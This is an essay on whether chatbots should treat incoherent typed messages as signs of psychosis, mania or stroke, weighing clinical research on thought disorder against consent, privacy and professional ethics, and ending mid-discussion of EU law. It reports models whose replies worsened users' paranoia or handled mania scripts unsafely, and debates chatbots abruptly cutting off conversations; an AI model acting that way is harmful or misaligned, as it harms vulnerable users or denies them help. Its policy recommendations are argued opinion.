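# Should language models infer users' mental states from the form of their speech?

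## Disordered speech and what clinicians infer from it

Psychiatrists have long treated speech that is hard to follow as a possible sign of psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality through hallucinations, delusions or disorganised thinking, or of mania, a state of abnormally raised mood and energy. Some of what people type to chatbots is hard to follow in the same ways: the topic drifts, sentences do not connect, and words are used in odd senses. Some people think a chatbot should treat such incoherence as a warning sign, as a psychiatrist might, while others think it should not make that inference. Still others think it should adapt its reply without drawing conclusions about the person.

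The disagreement is about the form of speech, meaning how someone connects, orders and words what they say. Content is the beliefs, plans or feelings they express. Two invented messages to a chatbot show how much form and content can differ.

One user writes: "My neighbour has put a transmitter behind our shared wall, and since March it has been passing my thoughts to the police. Please help me draft a polite letter asking the council to remove it." Another writes: "need trains for thursday, thursday is bins, the bins went green, green like the school jumper, that itched, which one gets in before lunch."

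The transmitter message is alarming in content, but its form is faultless. The train message contains no strange beliefs, but its writer digresses about bins and a jumper before asking for a timetable.

Karl Jaspers, the German psychiatrist and philosopher, took this distinction from Kant and brought it into psychiatry, according to Passby and Broome's *Thought disorder* (2017). Psychiatrists have traditionally relied on form for diagnosis, because it seems to vary less between cultures, and on content to understand a patient's distress and judge risk. A chatbot can therefore get some idea from the transmitter message of what the user fears and might do next. The train message, if it indicates anything clinical, points towards a diagnosis but gives the chatbot almost no information about danger.

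### Formal thought disorder and its signs

Clinicians call disorganised or impoverished speech "formal thought disorder" when they take it as a sign of disorganised thinking. Under DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, they infer the disorganised thinking from the person's speech, as Ratana, Sharifzadeh and colleagues note in *A Comprehensive Review of Computational Methods for Automatic Prediction of Schizophrenia* (2019). Mildly disorganised speech is common, so the manual's criterion requires speech disorganised enough to substantially impair communication.

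Clinicians divide the signs into positive ones, where something abnormal is present, such as drifting between topics, invented words or a flood of talk, and negative ones, where something is missing, usually speech itself. The definitions below draw on Passby and Broome and on Hopkins Guides' *Thought Disorder*, a clinical reference page. The examples are invented.

| Sign | Kind | What the listener meets | Example |
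|---|---|---|---|
| Derailment, or loose association | Positive | Speech slides from one idea to another that is only obliquely related, or unrelated | "I started the job on Monday, Monday was a full moon, the moon is bad for fishing." |
| Tangentiality | Positive | A reply misses the question | Asked whether the tablets helped a sore knee: "You kneel in church, and the church roof leaks." |
| Incoherence ("word salad") | Positive | Connection fails even within a sentence | "The ladder of soup went under because and yellow." |
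| Pressured speech | Positive | Talk comes in excess, often fast and hard to interrupt | "I rang him, then his boss, I've got forty pages of plan, no wait, there's more, listen." |
| Poverty of speech | Negative | Little speech, and none volunteered | Asked about the past month: "Fine." Asked what happened in it: "Nothing." |

Pressured speech and poverty of speech are hard to recognize in typed text. A chatbot that receives text cannot hear how fast someone is talking or try to interrupt them, and short replies such as "fine" are ordinary in typed conversation. Derailment, tangentiality and incoherence are easier to recognize in text, which is why arguments about chatbots mostly concern them.

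The clinical vocabulary for disordered speech is more than a century old. Emil Kraepelin, the German psychiatrist who first defined schizophrenia, described patients whose line of thought left its track. One of them, asked what year it was, answered "It may be Australia", moving from years to continents. According to *Describing schizophrenic speech* (McKenna and Oh, 2005), Kraepelin's English translators supplied the word "derailment". Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who coined the term schizophrenia, went further in his 1911 book by making "loosening of associations" fundamental to the illness. He believed the disease haphazardly cut some of the threads that normally guide thinking from one idea to the next.

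Bleuler's best-known illustration is a patient's letter to his mother. It moves from the pen to the London factory that made it, from London to geography lessons, from the geography teacher to his black eyes, then to the green eyes of snakes and to blind people. Each step makes sense, but Bleuler found that the letter lacked a purpose, because the patient told his mother nothing about how he was or what might interest her. Clinicians now use the term "loss of goal" when sentences connect to one another in this way but serve no overall purpose.

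Nancy Andreasen, an American psychiatrist, turned these impressions into definitions that raters could agree on. The first part of her *Thought, Language, and Communication Disorders* defined each sign as a behaviour and deliberately avoided claims about the thinking beneath it. Raters who used the definitions on live and tape-recorded interviews agreed well on most of them. The resulting Thought, Language and Communication scale became the standard instrument. Kuperberg and Caplan (2003) single it out because it simply describes abnormal speech in an interview, while other scales make assumptions about what thought disorder is. Andreasen's *Scale for the Assessment of Positive Symptoms* (1984) also lists disordered forms of speech separately from delusions.

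### Who shows the signs

In the second part of the same work, Andreasen (1979) rated 113 patients with mania, depression or schizophrenia and found that loose association was frequent in mania as well as in schizophrenia. Its presence alone therefore does not identify schizophrenia. Some signs regarded as alarming, such as invented words and sudden blocking, were too rare to have much diagnostic use.

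Among the 45 patients with schizophrenia, the most common signs were derailment, loss of goal, tangentiality and poverty of content (wordy but vague speech). Poverty of speech and pressured speech were moderately common and incoherence moderately uncommon, according to the summary in *Schizophrenia and the structure of language* (Covington, He and colleagues, 2005). The popular idea of word salad is therefore a poor guide to how a psychotic person is likely to sound. Depressed patients also showed some derailment, loss of goal and poverty of speech.

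Andreasen and Grove (1986), in *Thought, Language, and Communication in Schizophrenia*, added a comparison with healthy people. They rated thought disorder in 94 volunteers and 100 patients, with 25 patients in each of four groups: mania, schizoaffective disorder (which combines psychosis with a mood disorder), disorganised schizophrenia and paranoid schizophrenia. The patients with mania showed substantial thought disorder, and the volunteers showed a modest amount. Six months later, most of the signs had gone in the patients with mania but persisted in those with schizophrenia, and negative signs were the best predictors of outcome.

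More recent figures quantify the overlap, though they are upper limits from a scattered literature. *Linking spontaneous speech, cognition, and psychopathology across affective and psychotic disorders* (2026) cites rates of formal thought disorder of up to 81% in schizophrenia and in bipolar disorder, up to 60% in schizoaffective disorder and up to 53% in major depression. Researchers have also found the disorder in 6% of healthy controls.

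The detailed pattern of signs can partly separate schizophrenia from mania, even if no single sign does. According to the review *Linguistic findings in persons with schizophrenia*, derailment, tangentiality and pressured speech are strongest in manic episodes, while poverty of speech and of content stand out in schizophrenia. But *Differences in single positive formal thought disorder symptoms* compared acutely ill patients with schizophrenia or mania whose overall level of positive signs was similar, and found clear differences only in poverty of content and perseveration (the needless repetition of words or ideas). Derailment did not clearly differ between the groups, so on its own it gives a clinician little help in choosing between the diagnoses.

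The largest recent study of disordered speech, *The functional relevance of a short assessment of formal thought disorder in psychosis* (Bambini, 2026), examines what such speech predicts about a person's life. Its 666 participants, most of whom had a psychiatric diagnosis, described three pictures for up to a minute each. Raters scored eight features from the transcripts with the short form of the Thought and Language Index, which Liddle, Ngan and colleagues designed to detect subtle disorder. Picture descriptions make it easier to rate the form of speech separately from its content, because in an ordinary clinical interview bizarre beliefs can raise the rating for illogical speech.

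The features fell into three groups: impoverishment (little speech, weak goal), peculiarities (odd words and sentences) and loosening (loose and illogical connections). Impoverishment and peculiarities predicted poorer social and occupational functioning 3 to 12 months later, with small to medium effects (standardised coefficients of −0.20 and −0.34). Loosening did not reliably predict functioning, which weakens the case for having a chatbot react to sliding topics. Loosening may still be informative about illness, because this result concerns only functioning and the study's network analysis placed looseness upstream of the other positive signs.

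### Thought, language or listener

These findings don't establish whether the raters were rating disordered speech or disordered thought. Bleuler assumed that the fault lay in thought, whereas Kraepelin gave a reason. He could still trace links between ideas in a nearly unintelligible answer to the question "Are you ill?", and he concluded that something more than verbal expression had gone wrong. Passby and Broome caution that the name "formal thought disorder" assumes that disordered speech reflects disordered thought, which may not be true.

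Linguists offered a different account in the 1970s. Elaine Chaika studied one patient who spoke normally for weeks at a time and abnormally during what her psychiatrists called psychotic episodes. Chaika listed four abnormalities: the patient missed the word she intended, drifted to words related in sound or meaning to ones she had just used, broke the rules of syntax or discourse, and did not notice her errors. Chaika considered this a disorder of language. Victoria Fromkin replied in 1975 that healthy people do all of this in ordinary slips of the tongue except disrupt discourse, which she attributed to causes outside language.

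Covington and colleagues think, with good reason, that Fromkin's reply fails. Healthy speakers make single slips and then return to their plan, but Chaika's patient produced nine syllables of gibberish at a stretch and strung together 10 or 20 sentences joined only by word associations. Healthy speakers also correct an error as soon as someone points it out, whereas speakers with schizophrenia do not. Chaika and Fromkin were closer on the point most relevant here, though, since neither regarded derailed discourse as an everyday slip. They disagreed about whether to classify it as a language problem.

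Sherry Rochester and J. R. Martin, also linguists, criticised the inference itself in 1979. They found that a textbook described "loosening of associations" as thought that seemed haphazard, illogical and confused, which made the definition circular because it led back to "thought disorder". They argued that clinicians have to rely on their experience of failing to follow someone, and that calling a speaker incoherent is in large part a report of one's own confusion. Later researchers built on this. *A Comparative Study of Manic vs Schizophrenic Speech Disorganization* (1986) starts from the premise that thought disorder is speech that listeners cannot organise into a single coherent whole. In its model, manic speakers jump between structures that are each coherent, while speakers with schizophrenia have trouble building any structure.

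The argument has never quite ended, and it still shows in the rating scales. *Analysis of conceptual overlap among formal thought disorder rating scales in psychosis* (Voppel, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2025) compared 103 items from seven scales. "Poverty of thought" meant a small quantity of speech in one scale, a patient's own experience in another, and a failure to keep up a conversation in a third.

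The listener account cannot fully explain disordered speech. In the 1930s the American psychiatrist Norman Cameron asked patients to complete sentences such as "A man fell down in the street because...". One patient completed this same sentence with "Of the World War" when severely ill and "Because he slipped" after partial recovery. Yet much also depends on the listener, because Cameron patiently decoded a good deal of what his patients said. A patient who claimed to "have menu three times a day", for example, meant meals. McKenna and Oh compare such speech to an idiom that a listener can translate with effort.

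If incoherence depends partly on the listener, a language model will classify different people as incoherent than a human would. Developers train models to recover a likely request from messy input, and most current models would answer the train message without difficulty. They may show no sign of confusion at text that would stop a human reader. But a model may lack the context to follow private nicknames, a reference to last night's conversation or a local turn of phrase that a friend would understand. Clinical research on disordered speech concerns speech as human interviewers heard it, so its findings may not hold for whatever a model flags as odd.

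Palaniyappan (2021) notes in *More than a biomarker* that schooling, dialect, first language and familiarity with the listener all shape how people speak, so a marker taken from speech describes a person in a particular situation. Each of these factors can confound the marker by changing the score for reasons other than illness. Human listeners can make such errors too, and unfamiliarity with dialect is one suspected contributor to the misdiagnosis of Black patients. The situation is unusual with chatbots because people dictate, paste in fragments, type on a bus, or write as they would into a search engine.

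### What a clinician has to go on

A psychiatrist who hears derailed speech rarely has to rely on that evidence alone. The patient's history may record an earlier episode. The psychiatrist can also notice flat intonation, long pauses, agitation or the smell of alcohol. Signs of drinking matter because, as Passby and Broome note, intoxication and organic brain disease can also produce disordered speech. The psychiatrist can ask what the bins have to do with the trains and see whether the patient supplies the connection. A relative can say whether this way of speaking is new. A clinician who has met the patient before can compare it with how the patient spoke then. That comparison is probably the most valuable evidence, since Cameron's and Chaika's patients stood out most clearly against their own speech at other times. Disordered speech alone is still not enough to diagnose schizophrenia,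 because DSM-5 requires at least two kinds of symptom and signs of disturbance lasting six months.

A chatbot usually has only a few lines of text. It can ask a question, but the user can ignore it or close the window. Some products store past conversations or accept voice, which brings the information they have closer to what a clinician has, though a stored chat history is not a medical record.

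*The significance of thought disorder in diagnostic evaluations*, a 1974 study, put 42 clinicians in a position close to a chatbot's. They received proverb interpretations and writing samples from two people with schizophrenia, two with mania and two creative writers, without their histories or other symptoms. The clinicians diagnosed thought disorder more often in the writers and the patients with mania than in the patients with schizophrenia. Their suspected diagnoses never matched the real ones, and they could not tell the psychotic participants from the others. Six participants are far too few to give an error rate, and creative writers are a hard test, but in this study the text alone was not enough even for trained clinicians.

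### How to describe a test's accuracy

Researchers have since built software that scores disorganised speech from transcripts. Judging this software requires four statistics. Suppose 100 people take a test for a condition that 20 of them have.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test flags them | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Test does not flag them | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

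Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 16 of 24, or about 67%. Someone deciding how to act on a flag needs the positive predictive value, which falls as the condition becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

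Many tests produce a score rather than a yes or no, so the table depends on where the cut-off is set. AUC ("area under the curve") needs no cut-off and is the probability that a random person with the condition scores higher than a random person without it. Pairing each of the 20 people with each of the 80 gives 1,600 pairs, and an AUC of 0.85 means that the person with the condition scores higher in 1,360 of them. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. AUC doesn't account for how common the condition is, so a test for a rare condition can have a high AUC even if most of its positive results are false.

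### Four things a model might do

How accurate an inference has to be depends on what the model does with it, and a model can handle an incoherent message in at least four ways. Given the train message, it might detect that the phrases are loosely linked but not act on this. It might adapt its reply, giving one short answer about Thursday's trains and checking the departure station. It might comment on the user's state, for instance by asking whether they have been sleeping or suggesting that they talk to a doctor. Or it might alert someone else, such as a human reviewer at the company, a contact the user has named or an emergency service.

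A model can notice that a question is muddled and adapt to it without forming an opinion about the user's health, since a muddled question is harder to answer no matter who wrote it or why. Commenting on sleep or doctors, or sending an alert, does require such an opinion. A developer who has a model do either based only on the form of the user's speech is treating form as a clinical signal, meaning evidence about a person's health that is strong enough to act on.

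## The case for treating incoherence as a warning sign

Mental health researchers have argued for several years that chatbots should recognise users who are seriously unwell. In an early paper, *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (2024), Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan called recognising psychiatric emergencies, and responding without making them worse, "the bare minimum requirement for any mental health application". With guidance from psychiatrists, they wrote 16 short scripts in which a user shows signs of psychosis, mania, depression, self-harm, or suicidal or homicidal thoughts. They ran the scripts on ten models, and at least two psychiatrists labelled each conversation safe, borderline or unsafe. Only Claude 3 Opus passed, with 12 conversations labelled safe and 4 borderline. Every other model struggled with mania. Developers have since replaced those models, but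 researchers still make the same demand.

Ziv Ben-Zion, who studies trauma at the University of Haifa, wants chatbots to step in before a crisis. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) argue that existing safeguards concentrate on overt harms such as suicidality. By the time those appear, an unhealthy pattern may have been building for weeks or months. Their safeguard, SHIELD, is a second language model that reads each exchange and adds a warning if it finds signs of over-attachment, manipulation or growing isolation. In late 2025, TU Dresden (2025) and Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* publicised a similar proposal for a "Good Samaritan AI", an independent system that would monitor chatbots with lasting memory, detect risks early and direct users to support.

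These proposals are about emergencies and unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and none of them relies on the form of speech. Nothing in the train message would trigger SHIELD, for instance. But the reasoning behind them can be extended to form, as follows. People in psychosis or mania often don't realise they are ill, so they won't tell a chatbot that they are. Their speech may change early, and treatment does more good if it starts soon. Late at night, a chatbot may be the only thing they are talking to. A listener who notices the change and says nothing therefore fails them.

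### Illness that the user does not report

Some patients do not recognise that they are ill, which clinicians call a lack of insight. In one of the mania scripts that Grabb and colleagues wrote, the user is angry, has not slept for two days, feels "totally fine energy-wise" and asks whether skydiving or free-climbing is more fun. In another of the paper's examples, a person with schizophrenia asks for help removing a chip from their brain. Neither user describes their experience as a symptom, so a chatbot that waits for users to say they are ill will miss both cases.

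Both users reveal their state of mind in what they say, though, and a model can notice this without judging how well their sentences connect. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* found that GPT-4 and Claude identified the main risk in every written case they were given, although the cases concerned suicide, partner violence and substance misuse, and the authors warn that models may miss subtler signals. Supporters of attending to form can fairly reply that a disorganised person may never say anything alarming, which would leave form as the only evidence. But this doesn't tell us how many such people there are.

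Some evidence suggests that speech changes early in the development of psychosis. *Early intervention in schizophrenia* reproduces the criteria that a Melbourne clinic used to identify people at high risk of psychosis, which include formal thought disorder too mild to count as psychosis. The sign must have appeared at least weekly over the past month and worsened over the past year. A single muddled message can't meet that standard, but a chatbot with lasting memory might be able to detect a pattern that does. This is probably the best reason to take the Good Samaritan proposal seriously here.

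In Calcalist's interview *No one knows what’s going on between me and my ChatGPT*, Ben-Zion makes the point that a chatbot may be the only listener. Someone who can't sleep at two in the morning can talk to a chatbot but not to a therapist. If a teenager disclosed suicidal thoughts in therapy, the therapist would talk to the parents, whereas nobody else knows what the teenager tells a chatbot. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found that chatbot use that worsened psychosis was most common among patients in their first episode, so a chatbot may also be talking with someone before any clinician is.

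A chatbot is not able to judge a user's mental state just because it is the only one there. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, wants chatbots to direct people to human support earlier, yet writes, "We cannot reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript." Patients with disorganised, hard-to-follow thoughts may pose no risk to anyone, while some of the highest-risk patients say the least. This objection is awkward for anyone who would treat incoherence as a warning sign, because Morrin is a psychosis researcher who shares their aim.

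Supporters' best answer is that incoherence can be a warning sign without showing what is wrong. A bystander who hears a stranger talking confusedly at a bus stop can ask if the stranger is all right without diagnosing anything. A chatbot that only had to do the same would have a much easier task. But the bystander, like a clinician, has more than words to go on and can stay until help comes.

### Does earlier treatment help?

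There is strong evidence that treatment works. *What is Minimally Adequate Treatment of Psychosis* cites a meta-analysis of double-blind trials covering more than 28,000 people with acute schizophrenia, in which antipsychotic drugs improved symptoms, quality of life and functioning more than placebo did. The benefit of starting sooner is harder to show. Researchers study it through the "duration of untreated psychosis", the time between the first psychotic symptoms and the start of treatment.

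The most encouraging example is TIPS, a Scandinavian project that ran from 1997 to 2000. Before it began, the median delay before treatment in Rogaland, Norway, was 26 weeks, and the mean was 2.1 years because a few people went untreated for a very long time. *The Effect of Substance Use on 10-Year Outcome in First Episode Psychosis* (Weibell, Melle and colleagues, 2018) describes how the project ran information campaigns for the public, family doctors and schools, accepted referrals by phone, and guaranteed an assessment within 24 hours for any suspected psychosis. Delays in Rogaland fell. According to *Exploring key determinants of health among individuals with serious mental Illness*, patients whose illness the project caught early did better at every follow-up, up to ten years.

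TIPS looks less typical when compared with other studies. *Duration of Untreated Psychosis and Outcomes in First-Episode Psychosis* (Salazar de Pablo, Guinart and colleagues, 2024) pooled 33 studies with 9,093 participants. It separated early detection (finding people sooner) from early intervention (giving them specialist care from a team once they are found). The figures below are differences between groups in standard deviations (Hedges' g), where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Positive numbers favour the early group.

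| Outcome | Early detection, at entry to care | Early intervention, at follow-up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quality of life | No reliable difference | 0.60 |
| Employment | No reliable difference | 0.43 |
| Negative symptoms | No reliable difference | 0.42 |
| Hospital admissions | No reliable difference | 0.34 |
| Overall symptoms | No reliable difference | 0.30 |
| Functioning | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Positive symptoms | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

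A chatbot that noticed disordered speech would be doing early detection, but most of the demonstrated benefit is in the other column. The programmes also shortened the delay before treatment only slightly, by 0.17. That figure may understate the value of outreach, because a good campaign also finds people who have been ill for years and would otherwise have stayed untreated, which raises the average delay. The detection column also covers only people's condition when they entered care, so it leaves out any later benefits. Even so, these results give little reason to expect much from detection unless good care follows it.

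Some of the apparent benefit of early treatment may also be due to lead-time bias. Suppose two people fall ill on the same day and get worse at the same rate, but one enters treatment after 3 months and the other after 18. Researchers who assess each of them a year after entry will see the first at month 15 of the illness and the second at month 30, so the second will look worse even if early treatment did nothing. *Lead-Time Bias Confounds Association Between Duration of Untreated Psychosis and Illness Course* (2020) tested this explanation with 2,137 observations of people with schizophrenia, from childhood to 20 years after their first admission. It found that the length of the delay before treatment no longer predicted the course of the illness when time was counted from the onset of psychosis, and concluded that the apparent benefit may be an artefact of early detection.

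People who favour early treatment can answer that months of untreated psychosis are bad in themselves, whatever their effect over the next 20 years. This seems right, and it is enough for the argument about chatbots. Lead time also explains the TIPS results less well, since a head start of some months should matter little after a decade.

A more practical problem is that someone persuaded by a chatbot to seek help may still face a long wait. *Reducing Duration of Untreated Psychosis* suggests that specialist services may lose much of their benefit once the delay reaches about 12 weeks. TIPS could promise an assessment within a day. In the United States, Grabb and colleagues note, the wait for a first in-person appointment with a psychiatrist can average more than two months, which would use up most of those 12 weeks.

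### Stroke and other urgent causes

Psychosis develops over weeks or months, but some other causes of incoherent writing need treatment within hours. *Aphasic Dystextia as Presenting Feature of Ischemic Stroke in a Pediatric Patient* (Lakhotia, Sachdeva et al., 2016) describes a 17-year-old who woke at six with a clumsy right hand and could not form coherent sentences. When her mother asked her to explain by text, she sent a message at 6:14 that began "Would you can won't write wouldn't write for a while long time". A brain scan showed a stroke.

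Doctors call this inability to text coherently "dystextia". Of seven reported cases, five were caused by strokes, one by a migraine and one by a brain tumour. In one of the stroke cases, doctors scrolled back through the patient's messages to find when the texting had changed. This told them when the stroke had begun, so they could give a clot-dissolving drug. *Dystonia as a Presenting Feature of Acute Ischemic Stroke* puts the treatment window for that drug at about four and a half hours. Low blood sugar, intoxication and delirium (sudden confusion, often caused by an infection or a drug) can also garble what someone writes, and all can be emergencies.

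The case is most persuasive when incoherence may be a sign of a medical emergency such as a stroke. A chatbot could say that the last message was hard to follow, ask whether the user feels unwell or has a weak arm, and tell them to call an ambulance if so. It would not need to suggest that the user is mentally ill.

The evidence covers only eight patients, and in none of them was garbled text the only symptom. Families noticed because they knew how the person usually wrote. Lakhotia and colleagues mention drunk texting and autocorrect as harmless explanations, and say that a change from the person's own norm is what matters. A chatbot may have a version of that norm if the user has been writing clearly for twenty minutes and then stops making sense, but not if the garbled message is the first. The girl's sentences break down from one word to the next, while the train message wanders between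 topics that are each easy to understand. The medical argument therefore supports watching for a sudden collapse of grammar or wording much more than it supports reacting to someone who digresses.

### Can a model avoid the inference?

Another argument is that language models already infer users' mental states from the form of their speech. A model computes each word of its reply from all the text before it, including the spelling, word order and abrupt changes of topic, so form will affect the reply whether or not the developer planned for it. On this view, developers can only choose between leaving the inference tacit and unexamined and making it explicit, so that they can define, test and correct it.

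There is some evidence that models respond to a user's state without being told to. In simulated conversations by Dohnány and colleagues (2026), summarised by Letters to Strangers, a user's paranoia shaped the chatbot's replies, which then intensified the paranoia. Grabb and colleagues asked models directly whether a user might be in an emergency, using conversations about psychosis and mania in which the largest Llama 2 model had replied badly. That same model answered yes in 65 of 100 samples, so it could often identify a problem it had handled badly. The researchers also found that telling the Llama 2 models that some users might be in an emergency, and giving them a few rules about preventing harm, made replies to the psychosis scripts safer on average but did not help with mania.

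These results aren't enough to support the argument. The smallest Llama 2 model output "yes" in all 100 samples, but every conversation in the test was an emergency, so a model that always output "yes" would have scored the same. And in the scripts the paper prints, the signs of illness are in what the user says rather than how they say it.

The argument is also incomplete, because a model can respond to the form of a message without inferring anything about the writer's health. A defender could say that form might still affect replies in harmful ways that nobody has examined, for example if a model answers scattered messages with scattered replies. That is a good reason for developers to test how replies change when the same request is disorganised, but it does not yet justify having the model warn the user.

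### What the view has to show

For this view to succeed, a model must recognise illness accurately enough in ordinary chat, not only in speech from psychiatric interviews. In tests by Ben-Zion and colleagues, SHIELD caught 59% of inappropriate exchanges with a companion chatbot, but the tests did not measure how well it recognised illness.

The model also needs a useful way to respond once it has noticed a warning sign. Showing a crisis line number has become the standard safe response, but MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* points out that little data supports it. Ben-Zion told Calcalist that if a user talks about suicide, a chatbot should stop the conversation and refer them to a professional, and suggested that it could do the same when a user asks for psychological counselling. Morrin thinks an abrupt stop may itself do harm. In psychotherapy, endings that are premature or imposed on the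 patient are associated with worse outcomes. Morrin compares a chatbot's hard refusal to a therapist who walks out when the conversation gets difficult, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

A chatbot that answers the question and then asks one of its own is therefore easier to defend than one that breaks off the conversation. The writer of the train message, for example, might get the timetable and then be asked whether they have been sleeping. Some people write like that when they are perfectly well, so asking everyone who does would be justified only if it led enough people to find help they would otherwise have missed.

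## The case against inferring mental states from how people write

Alternatively, a general chatbot could answer what people ask and respond to what they disclose, without treating how they write as evidence about their minds. On this view, if a user writes that they have not slept for four days, or that a neighbour's transmitter is sending their thoughts to the police, the chatbot should respond to that, because the user chose to mention it. It can also work out what the writer of the train message wants, but it should not form an opinion about the writer's health.

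One argument against inferring mental states from how people write is that the inferences will often be wrong, and may be wrong more often about some racial groups than others. Four other arguments would still have some force even if the software were accurate. They concern consent, people's authority to describe themselves, professional ethics, and what happens to an inference once someone has stored it.

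### Consent

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a formula by pasting in half a spreadsheet and writing, "its broke again, column D, no the other D." If the model also scores the message for thought disorder, it has carried out a small psychiatric assessment that the person did not request and doesn't know about. *Introducing ELLIPS* (Rocca, Pistilli and colleagues, 2024) sets out an ethical framework for research that infers psychiatric conditions from language. It says that patients should know how such a system reaches its predictions, how well it performs and how clinicians will use the results, but the person with the spreadsheet knows none of this.

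Researchers face the same problem with social media. Posts are a plentiful source of everyday writing, but the people who wrote them never agreed to have them searched for signs of mental illness. Stein, Bobrovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic benchmarking of NLP metrics for psychosis research*, gave this as their reason for using only speech from people who had given informed consent. Chatbot users, unlike people posting for friends, address their words to the system. But they don't seem to have agreed to such a search either, just as a customer who writes to a bank about a mortgage has not agreed to let the bank check the letter for dementia.

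The obvious objection to requiring consent is that the people who most need help may be the least likely to consent. Someone in psychosis may not believe they are ill, and nobody waits for permission before calling an ambulance for a person who has collapsed. But a bystander can see that someone has collapsed, while one odd message to a chatbot leaves it unclear whether there is an emergency at all. Defenders of the requirement can also reply that people can consent in advance. Someone who has had a manic episode could, while well, ask a chatbot to watch for signs of another and name a person to contact. This would suit people who know they are at risk, but it would not help those in a first episode, who have had no reason to set it up and whom advocates of early detection most want to reach.

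### Authority over one's own account

Philosophers use the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people as sources of knowledge, such as giving their word too little weight because of prejudice. Rocca and colleagues briefly apply it to psychiatric classification, citing the philosopher Anke Bueter. They worry that psychiatry may leave patients out of classifying disorders because it wrongly presumes their knowledge is irrelevant.

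The idea also applies to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot answers the train message with the timetable and asks whether the writer has been sleeping. The writer replies that they are fine and were typing while getting two children into their coats. A listener who trusts them will drop the subject, but one who has already taken the message as a sign of illness can discount the answer, because people in mania often say they are fine. Nothing the user says can then count against the inference. Silent inference is worse, because a user whose chatbot has simply become more guarded has no remark to point to and doesn't know there is anything to dispute.

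People are sometimes wrong about themselves, however. Clinicians sometimes have to set a patient's account aside, and agreeing with someone with mania that two days without sleep is a sign of good health would not help them. Opponents of inference can answer that a psychiatrist's patient can ask for reasons or get a second opinion, while a chatbot user usually can't do either.

This reply is good when a model infers silently or alerts someone else. It is much weaker when the model asks an open question and accepts the answer. A chatbot that writes "I couldn't follow the part about the bins. Does it affect your trip?" lets the user say what they meant, so concern for the user's authority is a reason to ask some questions.

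### The Goldwater rule

In 1964, 1,189 American psychiatrists who had not examined Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, told the magazine *Fact* that he was psychologically unfit for the office. The episode led the American Psychiatric Association to adopt the Goldwater rule in 1973. The rule bars members from giving a professional opinion on a public figure's mental health unless they have examined the person and have authorisation to disclose the result, according to Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever*. The argument is that a chatbot should not diagnose a stranger from four lines of text when a psychiatrist may not diagnose a politician from years of speeches.

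The American Psychiatric Association's *APA remains committed to supporting Goldwater Rule* gives three reasons for the rule. One is that psychiatric evaluation requires consent, and this applies fully to chatbots. Another is that a proper opinion requires a medical history and a first-hand examination. This applies in part, because a chatbot can question the user, which the psychiatrists in the *Fact* survey could not do with Goldwater, but it rarely has a history and cannot examine anyone. The third is that remote diagnosis may stigmatise people with mental illness. This hardly applies to a chatbot's private remark to a user, unless someone else obtains the conversation.

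The analogy to the Goldwater rule also fails because the purposes differ. A psychiatrist who comments on a politician for a magazine is not trying to help the politician, whereas a chatbot that asks about sleep may help the user. The bystander at the bus stop is a closer comparison, and the rule would not stop a psychiatrist from doing what the bystander does. The rule also binds only members of the American Psychiatric Association. Other professions may set their own standards, as Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* notes.

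The Goldwater Rule is controversial even among the psychiatrists it covers. KevinMD's *The Goldwater Rule and the cost of psychiatric silence* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that it has grown from a ban on remote diagnosis into a near-total restriction that paralyses the profession. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law complains that the association's president in 2016–17 defended the rule merely by restating it. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't rebut the arguments about consent and examination.

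The analogy therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that a chatbot should not tell a user which condition they seem to have. The American Medical Association (AMA) likewise says that a chatbot should not diagnose or suggest conditions such as anxiety or depression. This does not rule out explaining what mania is to someone who asks, just as the Goldwater rule lets psychiatrists discuss psychiatric issues in general.

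### What happens to a stored inference

If a company records "possible psychosis" next to a user's name, a hacker can steal the record, a court can demand it, and an employer or insurer may want to buy it. Rocca and colleagues warn that others could use models that infer mental states from language to profile and target people, as when employers screen job applicants for diagnostic labels. The AMA's *AI chatbots and mental health* urges the US Congress to limit how much sensitive information developers collect and keep, and to give users a meaningful way to delete their conversation history.

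A fair objection is that chat logs already contain far more damaging material than a coherence score. People tell chatbots about affairs, debts and suicidal thoughts, so a score seems to add little. Anyone who obtains the log can also score it later, so a developer who does not score it has not protected the user.

Defenders can reply that a label is much easier to misuse than a conversation. A company can search millions of accounts for a label in seconds, and the label looks like a medical finding even though it may be false. It can also attach to someone who has disclosed nothing private, as with the train message, which reveals little beyond the writer's travel plans and bin day. But the objection is right that saved conversations can be scored later, and the remedy is to delete the text as well. Most of this argument doesn't apply to a model that asks a question during the conversation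 and stores nothing extra, but it does apply to one that alerts a human reviewer, because the alert is a record.

### Inferred health data in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits companies from processing health data and other sensitive information unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice suggest that the prohibition can cover sensitive information that someone has only inferred.

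In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that data count as sensitive if others can deduce a sensitive fact from them. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required people receiving public funds to declare their interests, including those of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", as Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains. The authorities published the declarations online, and a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. According to Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, the court's position is that the mere possibility of such a deduction is enough.

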